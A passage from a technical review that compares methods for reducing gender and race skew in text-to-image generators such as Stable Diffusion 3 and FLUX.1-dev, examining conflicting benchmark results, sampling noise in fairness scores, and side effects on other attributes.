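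Chen and colleagues object that fine-tuning means maintaining a separate copy of the model for each target. Adapters make the storage a minor problem. LightFair's adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 3.7 million parameters, which take up about 7 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 1.7 gigabytes for the U-Net. Having to train again for each target is a bigger obstacle.

Operators can also combine adapters. Loading LightFair's separate gender and race adapters together reduced the average gap between the six combined groups from 0.29 to 0.14 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with no further training. Operators can adjust the proportions without retraining by using an adapter for only some of the images. If the original model generates 90% men and the corrected one 50%, using the adapter for a random half of the images would give 70% men.

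### Effects on other requests

Fine-tuning can change how a model handles requests that need no correction. When Shen and colleagues trained one model on occupations, sports and personal descriptions together, it seemed more likely to blend male and female features in one person. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the scores of assistants that answer in text by about 10% on a general test.

LightFair's side effects appear small, but the evidence is limited. Its pictures for 16 prompts written by real users looked almost identical to the original model's. With the prompt "doctor", 5 of 100 faces were close to the classifier's boundary between male and female, compared with 6 of 100 before the correction.

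Inference-time methods also have side effects. On 200 ordinary captions, FairFlow kept about 99% of the original score for prompt fidelity and image quality when it corrected gender or race alone. When it corrected both, it kept 98% on FLUX.1-dev and 94% on Stable Diffusion 3. An operator can avoid this loss by leaving the correction off for captions that do not involve people.

Users can turn off a separate adapter for some prompts, but a correction merged into the weights applies to every prompt, including historical ones. Training that carries over to occupations it did not cover might therefore also change who appears as a medieval blacksmith.

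### Switching the correction off

Anyone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can skip prompt rewriting, steering or selection by leaving out the relevant code, and can remove a separate adapter just as easily. These corrections therefore work only when the person running the model chooses to use them.

A developer who wants the correction to stay in place can merge the adapter into the weights and release only the merged model, which makes the correction the default. Users then cannot subtract the adapter unless they have a copy of it or of the original weights. This offers no protection for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its original weights are already public. For a new model, merging makes the correction harder to remove, but users could still bring the skew back by fine-tuning the weights again.

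## Head-to-head tests of skew and quality

Most papers compare a new correction only with similar ones, but three studies tested several kinds of correction on the same generator with the same prompts. Fu and colleagues did this to test FairImagen, Chen and colleagues to test FairFlow, and Zhao and colleagues to test Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD). Each team compared its own method with competing methods that it had set up itself. None tested generating surplus images and selecting a balanced set from them.

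The results conflict in places. On Stable Diffusion 3, FairImagen has a gender score of 0.56 in its own paper and 0.17 in the FairFlow paper. Prompting gives the best balance in the FairImagen paper, but a method with the same label badly damages the images in the FairFlow paper.

### FairImagen and its rivals on Stable Diffusion 3

Fu and colleagues tested the methods on 100 occupations, with twelve images each. They tuned every method on 20 other occupations to maximise the average of the fairness score, CLIPScore and MUSIQ.

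In the table, word swapping exchanges gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", to create extra examples. Gendered-word projection removes the directions along which the embeddings of such words vary most. The group vector, which is added to the prompt's embedding, is the difference between a group-specific embedding and a neutral one. The quality columns come from the gender test, and the last two columns come from a test that corrected gender and race together.

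| Correction | Gender | Race | CLIPScore | MUSIQ | Gender, both corrected | Race, both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 | 0.163 | 0.193 |
| Group terms in the prompt | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.690 | 0.478 |
| General appeal | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.755 | 0.601 | 0.287 | 0.304 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.771 | 0.541 | 0.537 | 0.320 |
| Word swapping | 0.547 | 0.358 | 0.772 | 0.549 | 0.362 | 0.270 |
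| Group vector | 0.507 | 0.370 | 0.776 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.256 |
| Gendered-word projection | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.782 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.286 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.769 | 0.528 | 0.320 | 0.235 |
| FairQueue | 0.197 | 0.118 | 0.809 | 0.621 | 0.057 | 0.340 |

Group terms had the best score in every fairness column, with little change in measured quality. FairImagen came second on gender, only 0.013 ahead of word swapping. The two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.016 across ten random seeds, so this test doesn't show that FairImagen is better on gender alone. FairImagen leads much more clearly when both attributes are corrected, scoring 0.537 against 0.400 for the next embedding method.

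Fu and colleagues misleadingly label the group vector as Li and colleagues' method. The original vectors are learned and act in the middle layer of the U-Net, a component Stable Diffusion 3 lacks. The 0.507 is therefore evidence about simple embedding arithmetic, not about the original method.

### FairFlow and its rivals on two transformers

Chen and colleagues reused much of this setup, including the fairness formula, the DeepFace classifier and 100 test occupations. They generated six images per occupation instead of twelve and added a second generator, FLUX.1-dev. They left out group terms, the strongest method in the earlier test, and used appended instructions as their only prompt method.

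In the table, CLIPScore and MUSIQ are averages over the gender, race and combined tests.

| Generator and method | Gender | Race | Gender and race | CLIPScore | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unmodified | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| Appended instructions | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.323 | 0.680 | 0.741 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.286 | 0.666 | 0.730 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.210 | 0.705 | 0.728 |
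| Bias-neuron tuning | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.721 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unmodified | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Appended instructions | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.452 | 0.574 | 0.488 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.508 | 0.695 | 0.745 |
| FairImagen | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.174 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| Bias-neuron tuning | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.710 | 0.738 |
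| FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

FairFlow had the highest average fairness on both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, and its quality scores stayed within 5% of the unmodified model's. On Stable Diffusion 3, appended instructions balanced gender slightly better than FairFlow did but lowered MUSIQ by about a third. They left MUSIQ unchanged on FLUX.1-dev.

The rankings are less secure for two reasons. Chen and colleagues set FairFlow's strength separately for each case, for example 7.0 for gender and 2.0 for the combined test on FLUX.1-dev, but they do not report how they tuned the other methods. Weak Guidance also gave odd results on Stable Diffusion 3, where it had no effect on race alone but achieved the best score of all when it corrected race and gender together. Either its strength was badly wrong for race or one of the two runs had a fault.

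### SPD across classification, search and generation

Zhao and colleagues tested whether one correction works for several uses of an embedding. They classified people in FACET images into 52 occupations, searched 1,000 Flickr30K photographs with gender-neutral captions, and generated ten images for each of 83 occupations with SDXL. They repeated the generation test with CoDi, which handles several media.

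SFID overwrites 100 coordinates of the embedding, and CLIP-clip deletes the 60 coordinates most closely related to gender. Prompt-Debias places learned tokens before the prompt. DeAR trains a small network to add a correction (a residual) to each embedding. The classification and search results in the table are for CLIP ViT-B/32. "Wrong gender" is the share of images that contradict an explicit request for a man or a woman. The last column is the average share of the more common gender when the prompt names neither.

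| Method | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) | Right photo first (%) | Search skew | SDXL, wrong gender (%) | SDXL, more common gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 11.6 | 58.9 | 0.172 | 2.4 | 83.25 |
| DeAR | 50.1 | 10.4 | 59.5 | 0.139 | 44.6 | 99.88 |
| CLIP-clip | 51.6 | 10.8 | 57.7 | 0.092 | 2.1 | 82.05 |
| Prompt-Debias | 52.0 | 10.6 | 58.9 | 0.150 | 42.5 | 82.77 |
| SFID | 52.1 | 10.2 | 58.5 | 0.074 | 0.8 | 81.57 |
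| SPD | 51.3 | 9.9 | 59.7 | 0.070 | 0.8 | 78.66 |

DeAR did no harm in search but failed badly on SDXL. Its error rates for "man" and "woman" prompts differed by 89.3 points and averaged 44.6%, so one kind of prompt must have failed 89.3% of the time and the other never. SDXL was drawing nearly everyone as the same gender, regardless of the prompt. On CoDi, the error rate barely changed, from 5.5% to 5.4%. Zhao and colleagues ran DeAR with default settings, so the failure on SDXL may come from a poor match with that model rather than a flaw in the idea of a trained residual.

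SPD has the best fairness figures in the table, but its lead over SFID in classification and search is well within the reported variation. The parity gaps were 9.9 points for SPD and 10.2 for SFID, with standard deviations of about 0.8. The researchers justified removing five directions partly with results from Flickr30K, which they also used for the search test.

SPD cut search skew by 59% but reduced the more common gender's share in SDXL's images by less than five percentage points. A correction that works well for ranking photographs may therefore do little to reduce skew in generated images, even when both systems use CLIP embeddings.

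### Why FairImagen scores 0.56 and 0.17

The two tests of FairImagen on Stable Diffusion 3 differ in more than the result.

| | Fu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per occupation | 12 | 6 |
| Prompt | "Generate a photo of a face of a CEO" | "a photo of a face of a CEO" |
| Tuning of FairImagen | On 20 separate occupations | Not reported |
| Gender score, unmodified | 0.167 | 0.113 |
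| Gender score, FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.173 |
| CLIPScore, unmodified | 0.785 | 0.707 |
| MUSIQ, unmodified | 0.574 | 0.749 |

The smaller number of images explains little of the 0.39 gap. If a method gives each image the same chance of showing a woman, halving the set from twelve images to six lowers the expected gender score by at most 0.09. The wording of the prompt could matter more, since Weak Guidance lost most of its benefit when Kim and colleagues changed the template, but the two templates here differ only by the word "Generate".

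The most likely cause is the strength of the correction. Most of FairImagen's effect comes from the noise that pushes each image towards a group. Projection alone scored only 0.167 in Fu and colleagues' ablation, close to the 0.173 in the rerun. Chen and colleagues describe FairImagen as projecting embeddings towards a neutral representation and do not mention the noise. Their quality scores fell slightly, so the method was changing the embeddings, but perhaps too weakly to change the person's gender. Running both settings on the same prompts would test this explanation, but neither team has published such a run.

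The unmodified generator's quality scores also differ between the two papers, even though both teams used the same version of CLIP. Its MUSIQ scores differ by 0.175, which is more than the effect of any correction in Fu and colleagues' table. Fu and colleagues stitched each set of twelve images into a grid before evaluation, which might lower MUSIQ compared with scoring the images separately. Whatever the reason, quality scores cannot be compared across the two papers.

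### What each study calls prompting

The studies disagree about prompting mostly because they use the word for different interventions. Fu and colleagues tested group terms, while Chen and colleagues tested appended instructions. Both teams cite Fair Diffusion, but neither tested its guidance term.

Prompt-Debias uses token vectors trained to make CLIP's matching scores less dependent on gender. These tokens have no ordinary meaning, and the method doesn't train an image generator to respond to them sensibly. In Zhao and colleagues' test, SDXL with these tokens drew the wrong gender for 42.5% of prompts that explicitly specified one.

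Only Fu and colleagues tested naming a group, and it was the best method in their comparison on gender and race. The poor results for appended instructions and learned tokens are therefore not evidence against naming a group.

### How small samples distort the scores

Random draws often split unevenly, as in the example with eight nurses, so even a perfectly unbiased generator does not score 1 when researchers average the fairness scores of separate prompts. If each image is equally likely to show a man or a woman, the average gender score for an even number of images n is

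average F = 1 − C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the images. For six images this is 1 − 20/64 = 0.69, and for twelve it is 1 − 924/4,096 = 0.77. The average falls further when there are more groups.

| Images per prompt | Two genders | Five racial groups | Ten combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

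Sampling noise hides differences between good methods because it pulls a balanced generator's score well below 1, while barely changing the score of a generator that almost always draws men. FairFlow's gender score of 0.60 comes from six images, so it is closer to what a balanced generator would score than its distance from 1 suggests.

A method that assigns groups by quota avoids this limit. The group-term prompts in Fu and colleagues' test asked for exactly six women and six men, so the score would have been 1 if every image had shown the requested gender. The actual score was 0.732, so either a fair number of images did not show the requested gender or DeepFace misclassified them. If all the failures for an occupation were in prompts for the same gender, about 27% of those prompts failed. Choosing the gender for each prompt by coin flip, with the same failure rate, would have lowered the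 score to about 0.68, still above FairImagen's 0.56.

These limits apply only to scores averaged over prompts. Zhao and colleagues' formula averages this way. The other two papers give the formula for F without stating whether they pool the images first, but their low baselines suggest that they average too. A pooled score of 0.167 would mean that 92% of people across 100 occupations were the same gender, although the list includes nurses and librarians. Gupta and Brown found that about 70% were men when they pooled images of 20 occupations from a version of the same generator.

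One column in Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with five racial groups. Five racial groups and two genders give ten combinations, and six images can cover at most six of them, so the highest possible score for a prompt is 0.556. FairFlow's average on FLUX.1-dev is exactly 0.556, which would mean that all 100 occupations produced six people from six different combinations. This is implausible, so the researchers probably used fewer racial groups or counted differently for this column. Readers cannot judge how good 0.556 is without knowing which.

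On Zhao and colleagues' skew measure, an unbiased generator would average 62.3%, not 50%, with ten images per occupation. SPD reduced skew from 83.25% to 78.66%, about 22% of the way to that unbiased level. The published values appear to come from a single run of 830 images and have no standard deviations. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a difference between two methods is one to two points. SPD's 4.6-point improvement is more than twice that, but SFID's 1.7-point improvement could be noise.

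Ablations can be even noisier. Fu and colleagues' unmodified generator has a gender score of 0.163 in the main test of combined corrections but 0.076 in the ablation that compares ways of combining them. FairImagen's score drops from 0.537 to 0.429 between the same two tests. Nearly all the gender scores in their ablations are multiples of 1/66, as they would be with eleven occupations and twelve images for each. If the ablations used those numbers, they tested each method on only about 130 images.

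Smith and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that compare a generator's performance across groups. They argue that most of these studies assume there should be no gap between groups and do not carry measurement uncertainty through to the result, which makes it hard to tell random variation from systematic unfairness.

### A newer benchmark with stronger stereotypes

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), who developed none of the methods above, built *IMPLICIT-Bench* from stereotypes that people had written down for earlier language-model tests. It contains 1,831 sets of three prompts. The first prompt in each set leaves an attribute open, such as the mover's gender in "a mover helping with relocation". The second specifies the stereotype (a man), and the third specifies the opposite (a woman). The stereotypes cover professions, religion and appearance as well as gender and race.

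The test includes only scenes where the open-weight generator Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so the results describe difficult cases. On open prompts, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of images and its opposite in 5%. The other three generators tested, including GPT Image 2, were about as stereotyped on these scenes. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images, so following instructions well did not make its defaults more balanced.

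The explicit prompts did not always override the stereotype, which is a problem for any correction that names a group. When all three images for an open prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. Similarly, in scenes with the strongest defaults, 47.6% of Stable Diffusion 3's images for the opposite request still showed the stereotype. This may partly explain why group terms fell short of a perfect score in Fu and colleagues' test, although the two studies used different scenes.

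Dai and colleagues then tried two kinds of correction on Qwen-Image, using only the open prompts. For rewriting, a language model revised the prompt to make the image less stereotypical. For steering, they added 2 × (opposite − stereotype) to the prompt's embedding, using the embeddings of two contrasting texts. A vision-language model gave each image a stereotype score b from 0 to 5 and judged whether it still depicted the prompt (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The combined score is

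S = 100 × average of Y(1 − b/5)

An image with b = 2 that still matches the prompt contributes 60, and one that shows a different scene contributes nothing.

| Correction | Stereotype score | Images matching the prompt | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting, stereotype not supplied | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting, stereotype looked up automatically | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
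| Rewriting, correct stereotype supplied | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering with the explicit prompts, looked up | 2.58 | 65.7% | 27.9 |
| Steering with the explicit prompts, correct stereotype | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |
| Steering with two newly written scenes, correct stereotype | 1.01 | 23.2% | 14.8 |

Both methods helped substantially only when they received the correct stereotype for the prompt. The automatic search found it 40% of the time. When the researchers removed the correct entry from the database and the search had to use a stereotype from another prompt, no version improved on the unmodified generator. These substitutes often matched the prompt's subject but not the relevant attribute. For an army commander, the right contrast was between intimidating and kind, but the search returned one between smart and scruffy dress.

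Steering with two newly written scenes reduced stereotyping the most, to a score of 1.01. The score fell mostly because 77% of the images no longer showed what the prompt described, which made this reduction the least useful.

These results are weaker evidence against prompt interventions than they may seem. The rewriter did not assign a group to each image. Even with the correct stereotype, it ended the mover prompt with a general appeal, "regardless of gender". In addition, S measures the absence of the stereotype rather than balance, so eight female movers would score better than four women and four men.

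The same model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the rewrites and scored the images. When a different model rescored the images for 297 of the prompts, supplying the correct stereotype still reduced stereotyping, but no method significantly improved S. The evidence that these corrections reduce stereotypes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so without making the images less faithful to the request.

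### Damage that CLIPScore and MUSIQ can miss

MUSIQ does not use the prompt, so a sharp, attractive picture of the wrong thing can score well. Averaging CLIPScore over every image hides occasional failures. In Fu and colleagues' test, ITI-GEN had a slightly higher CLIPScore than group terms (0.769 against 0.766), but Teo and colleagues had found obvious failures, including pictures of dogs, when ITI-GEN was used with an earlier generator.

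Asking a yes-or-no question about each image makes failures easier to see. In Dai and colleagues' figures, rewriting without a supplied stereotype lowered the share of matching images by eleven percentage points. They did not report CLIPScore, so it is unclear whether that metric would have shown the same drop.

Some damage to image quality is visible only when a set of pictures is viewed together. Fu and colleagues note that correcting gender and race together made the backgrounds and styles of their CEO pictures inconsistent. A user who wanted matching portraits for a website would notice this, but neither metric compares the pictures with each other.

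Both metrics also pool images from all groups. Suppose a correction leaves the MUSIQ score for pictures of men at 0.75 but lowers the score for pictures of women to 0.65. The average for a balanced set is 0.70, and readers can't tell from it that only the pictures of women got worse. None of the three comparisons reports quality separately for each group, although Smith and colleagues treat equal quality as a fairness goal in its own right.

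Combining fairness and quality into one score can hide a large loss of quality. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 3, appended instructions had the second-best combined score, 0.608, despite the large drop in image quality measured by MUSIQ. Weak Guidance kept almost all of the original quality but scored only 0.492 because it balanced the groups less well. A service that cannot accept visibly worse images would prefer Weak Guidance.

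### Side effects on other attributes

When the three comparisons correct one attribute, they report skew for that attribute alone, so they cannot show whether balancing gender also made the people in the images younger or whiter. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning and BendVLM both had side effects of this kind. Correcting two attributes together can still make one of them worse. When Fu and colleagues applied FairQueue to gender and race at once, the race score rose from 0.193 to 0.340 while the gender score fell from 0.163 to 0.057.

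In *BiasConnect*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) measured side effects more systematically. They used ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to correct eight attributes, one at a time, for 26 occupations. The attributes were gender, age, ethnicity, clothing, emotion, body type, disability and setting. In 29.4% of cases, correcting one attribute moved another attribute further from equal shares.

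That figure is hard to interpret because it counts any worsening, however small. Even if corrections had no side effects, random variation could make as many as half of the comparisons look slightly worse. A count of changes too large to be noise would be more informative.

Individual examples are clearer. Shukla and colleagues define the sensitivity of attribute y to a correction of attribute x as

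IS = distance of y from its target before − distance of y from its target after

so a negative value means that the side effect is harmful. To estimate it without running a correction, they generate images from prompts that name each group of x, combine them in equal numbers and check how y changed. For athletes, combining six ethnicities equally gave a value of −0.198 for gender, because the generator drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. For two genders, this means that the split moved about 20 percentage points further from even, which lowers F by about 0.4. An operator who added ethnic terms to prompts for athletes would need to set gender as well.

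Varying one attribute can also have useful side effects. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew informally dressed librarians as happy and formally dressed ones as serious, so varying the clothes also varied the expressions.

The estimates correlated at 0.70 with the changes that Shukla and colleagues measured after applying ITI-GEN. The estimates are useful for finding likely problems, but the correlation was only 0.40 for pharmacists. The distance formula also uses numerical positions for the categories. That makes sense for young, middle-aged and old, but ethnicities have no natural order, so the result can depend on how they are listed.

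The same team's follow-up, *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), uses these estimates to decide what to correct first. Its method, InterMit, lets the user weight each attribute and choose a target for it. Suppose gender and age have equal weight. If correcting gender is estimated to improve gender by 0.6 but worsen age by 0.2, the weighted gain is 0.2. If correcting age is estimated to improve age by 0.3 and gender by 0.2, the gain is 0.25, so InterMit starts with age. It then generates new images and repeats the process until the weighted skew falls below 0.35.

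InterMit ended with an average skew of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN, and needed 2.4 steps instead of 3.2. But InterMit made its corrections by adding group terms to prompts, so its better result may come from those terms rather than from the order of the steps. Running ITI-GEN's corrections in the order InterMit recommends would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the terms.

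Measuring side effects takes more images than the main comparisons used. Shukla and colleagues started with 48 images per prompt and found that discarding 16 changed the sensitivity values by 8%, while discarding all but eight changed them by 79%.
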